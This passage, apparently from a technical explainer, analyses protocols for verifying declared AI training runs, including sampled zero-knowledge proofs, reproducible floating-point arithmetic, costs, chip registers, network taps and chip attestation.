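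The first term grows with the length of the run because each step gives the trainer another root to attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a million steps raise the total to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. The fourth term covers one SNARK for the test step and one for each sampled step, so with k = 1,000 it reduces security by about 10 bits. The fifth is small if the commitment to the seed is hiding and binding.

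The third term is much larger. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor samples 1,000, the probability of missing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the dominant term and describe the protocol as detection-grade, rather than claiming the 2⁻¹²⁸ soundness error that is usual for SNARKs. The term does not involve cryptography, so it would be the same if the trainer replaced every argument in the design with a proof in the strict sense. For this protocol, the choice between arguments and proofs therefore matters much less than the number of steps sampled.

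The second term can be even larger, depending on how the trainer cheats. With e = 4,605, a product with 1% false entries escapes with probability 10⁻²⁰. But if the trainer alters only one entry in a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384, the auditor finds it with probability 0.014%, even when the step is in the sample. For the outputs of attention, the compute estimate allows only 500 checked entries because each takes much more work, and 1% false entries then escape with probability 0.7%. The second term also includes the chance that the auditor checks none of the wrong layers in a false step. To keep that chance below the third term when half the layers are wrong, the auditor has to check 25 layers in each sampled step. If only one layer is wrong, the auditor has to check them all.

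### What one false step could admit

A trainer may need only one false step. If a run of a million steps contains one false step, a sample of 1,000 steps includes it with probability 0.1%. For a run of 100,000 steps, the probability is 1%.

U5 is the only condition that links the weights before a step to the weights after it, so a step that breaks U5 can change the weights by any amount. In the toy run, the trainer could take the first step honestly, reach 0.20, and then write down 0.90. In a large run, a false step could replace the weights with those of a model trained elsewhere on other data. Every later step could correctly continue from the new weights, so proofs of those steps would all succeed. The tap does not rule this out, because the auditor compares the tap's digests with the trainer's values only at sampled steps.

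Claims about the run as a whole would then be false, because the committed dataset would not be the data that produced the final model, and the running total of computation would omit whatever produced the substituted weights. For such claims, the share of false steps is a poor measure of the harm.

A recursive argument covering every step would remove the third term, but it would introduce the extraction losses of recursion and would not by itself remove the sampling inside each step. That sampling would be enough to catch a replacement of nearly all the weights, but it could miss a step that altered only a few values.

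### Why the arithmetic has to match bit for bit

When the auditor picks a step, the trainer reruns it and opens the committed values. Changing one bit of one value changes the Merkle root, so the rerun has to reproduce the original exactly.

Ordinary training does not meet this requirement, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many threads and may combine the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, so two honest runs can gradually diverge.

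The private specification therefore fixes the order of addition, the rounding rule, the type of chip and the versions of the libraries. Circuits split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and check multiplication, addition and rounding as equations between whole numbers. The trainer can then prove facts about the run it actually carried out, which the earlier fixed-point systems do not allow. But the circuit has to match the chip's arithmetic exactly. Chips from different makers add numbers in different orders and treat very small numbers differently, so each currently needs its own hand-built circuit. A mistake in one of these circuits could cause honest trainers to fail the check.

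Matrix multiplication accounts for more than 99% of the constraints. The Llama 3.1 model includes the product of a 2,048 by 16,384 matrix and a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix. Checking every entry of that product would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, nearly twice the estimated budget for a whole training step.

In exact arithmetic there is a much faster check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. To test whether AB = C, the auditor picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This replaces one product of two matrices with three products of a matrix and a vector, which for the Llama example means about 1,600 times fewer multiplications. Take

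A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50),

where the semicolon separates the rows, and let r = (1, 10). Then Br = (65, 87), and both A(Br) and Cr equal (239, 543). If the last entry of C were 51, Cr would be (239, 553) and the check would fail.

Now suppose the machine rounds every result to two significant digits. It still computes C correctly, since all the numbers involved fit within that precision. But the second entry of Cr becomes 43 + 500 = 543, which rounds to 540. On the other side, 3 × 65 = 195 rounds to 200 and 4 × 87 = 348 rounds to 350, which gives 550, so the check rejects the correct product. If the trainer puts 51 in place of 50, the second entry of Cr becomes 43 + 510 = 553, which rounds to 550, and the check accepts the wrong product.

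In this design, the auditor therefore picks 4,605 random entries of each product, and the proof recomputes the sums behind them in the declared order with the declared rounding. Approximate sum-check might one day restore something like Freivalds' shortcut. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an open problem whose solution could reduce the main proving work by a factor of 10 to 100.

Hardware faults also cause problems for honest trainers. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. At the rates that large operators have published, a run the size of Llama 3.1's would have roughly 100 to 1,000 such faults. A rerun would not repeat the fault, so the trainer could not open the commitments for that step. If the faults fall in different steps of a million-step run, a sample of 1,000 steps has a 10% to 63% chance of including at least one. Recomputing from checkpoints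 makes this worse, because one fault spoils the replay of every later step up to the next checkpoint. Read strictly, the execution relation excludes nearly every honest frontier run. If an auditor forgives some failures, a cheating trainer can pass off deliberate changes as faults, and telling the two apart is another open problem.

### Measured and estimated costs for the trainer

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly from forcing the GPUs to give the same results every time. In their tests of this requirement on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100 GPUs, a step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the increase comes from the backward pass through attention.

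The rest is an estimate. The trainer must hash six sets of values per layer while training continues. A prototype hashing program slowed training by 1.6–3.3%, and the total assumes that a better one would reduce this to 0.5–1.5%. With the prototype, the total would be about 3–12%.

Larger clusters add overhead that the total omits. They usually split each matrix product among the GPUs in a machine, which then add up their partial results at every layer. In tests, the faster of the two settings that made this addition reproducible reduced communication bandwidth by 64%. This could add 6–10% to the time per step, although the team expects much of the communication to overlap with computation and plans custom software to avoid the bandwidth loss. No one has measured the overhead on a frontier-scale cluster.

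### The price of a sample large enough for the bound

All proving times and costs here are estimates. They assume about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150, and a proving speed of a million constraints per second on each GPU, which may be optimistic. A full step then has 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. Proving it on 1,024 GPUs, at a combined 10⁹ constraints per second, would take about 7 hours and cost about $14,000.

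The headline figure for auditing a $100 million run is $326,000, or 0.33%. That buys 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of single layers in one direction, 100 of six consecutive layers, and 10 of complete steps. The error of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, however, assumes 1,000 sampled steps. The following figures are for complete steps only, in a run of a million steps:

| Steps proved | Cost | Chance of missing everything if 1% of steps are false | Chance of catching a single false step |
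|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $140,000 | 90% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | $14 million | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | $14 billion | close to zero | close to 100% |

The cheaper checks in the $326,000 package help, but not enough to make up the difference. If each false step contains one false matrix product out of roughly 2,600, the whole package would have about a one-in-six chance of catching a trainer that falsified 1% of its steps. To get the stated error bound against such a trainer, the auditor needs the $14 million option, which raises the total overhead from 2–10% to about 16–24%. The 1,000 proofs would take 300 days on 1,024 GPUs, or 19 days on the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1.

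Even this may be too low, because the estimate for a "step" uses matrices with only 2,048 rows, one for each token. If a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations takes a million steps, each step processes about 15 million tokens, so the estimate covers about one part in 7,600 of a real step. Each entry of the weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, and checking the same number of entries over the full batch would multiply the constraints per step by about 200. The auditor could instead sample parts of the batch, but this would add another way to miss a false value, which the error bound does not include.

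The reply to Baker and colleagues' factor of 5 × 10⁵ therefore depends mostly on proving fewer steps. This is a legitimate way to reduce the cost, but it supports a weaker claim. At the estimated price, proving every step would still cost 140 times as much as the training.

Verifying a limit on total computation takes fewer checks if the trainer can exceed it only by using a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. A wider model does not fit the committed shape of the weights, so opening one well-chosen position reveals it. Extra layers change the gradients and the amount of network traffic. If the trainer uses ten times the declared data, two random openings of the input catch it with 99% probability, while catching a 10% excess with the same probability takes 49 openings. The tap can detect extra steps by counting the exchanges between machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues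 price this audit at $15,000 to $25,000. The audit does not address a single false step that brings in weights from another run, because the tap did not record the extra computation.

Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the full backward pass of a large language model in native floating point. The team calls this its highest-risk milestone and aims to do it first for a model with only a million parameters. If that fails, the protocol would need a redesign.

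### Runs that never enter the record

A trainer can satisfy U1 to U7 perfectly in one data centre while training a forbidden model in another.

Baker and colleagues therefore separate two tasks. The first is to check declared uses of computing power, and a proof of training could help with this. The second is to show that there are no undeclared uses, either on known chips or in hidden data centres. For the second task they rely on physical and human evidence, such as records of who holds each chip, power measurements, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work.

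Shavit proposes a chip register that starts at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. Software on each chip would save a hash of the weights in the chip's memory at random times, about once every ten days, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. He estimates that if there were 10 million chips worldwide, 232,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. About 232 inspectors could carry out these inspections, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

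Shavit's calculation assumes that the register is complete. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. He also expects to exempt some chips that do other scientific work until inspectors can tell such work from training. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the more pessimistic assumption that a trainer could spread a large run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well.

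### What taps and attested chips add

Even for a declared run, the auditor needs some evidence that does not come from the trainer. The network tap provides it by tying the record to signals that passed through real cables.

In the stronger version, the auditor owns the tap and has to trust that nobody has tampered with it and that it covers every link between machines. In the weaker version, a programmable network card in the trainer's own cluster computes the digests and signs them. The auditor has to trust the card's maker, its software and its secret key. Neither version covers traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

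The digests also depend on a secret key. Otherwise, an auditor could guess the traffic and test the guess against the digest. The tap and the trainer therefore share the key and keep it from the auditor. But a trainer that knows the key can compute a valid digest for invented traffic, so the digest is evidence only if it reaches the public record without passing through the trainer. The security analysis assumes an honest tap and does not cover collusion between the tap and the trainer.

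Two engineering problems remain. An open, auditable tap would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second. The auditor also needs a fixed rule for matching the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the model, but today's communication software for training changes its format depending on its settings.

The trainer also has reason to distrust the tap, which could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, as Baker and colleagues point out. They suggest that both sides use the same simple, open design, take random samples apart for inspection, and physically limit what the device can send out.

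Security features inside the AI chips could cover the traffic that taps miss. In attestation, a chip uses a key that its owner cannot extract to sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a result. This gives the most direct view of a computation, but the auditor has to trust the chip's designer and factory, and trust that the chip can resist an owner with unlimited physical access. Baker and colleagues consider current chips unlikely to meet this standard. They cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and Intel's 2024 count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Shavit also accepts that an owner can defeat attestation, but expects most physical attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find.

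Researchers disagree about how soon specialised verification hardware could be ready. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a cycle of six to ten years for new verification chips, which they give as a reason to prefer their own design. Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years of serious effort, using narrow-purpose devices and a data centre that both sides have inspected. Their plan does not need a zero-knowledge proof of the training run, because the sensitive checks would take place inside the shared data centre.
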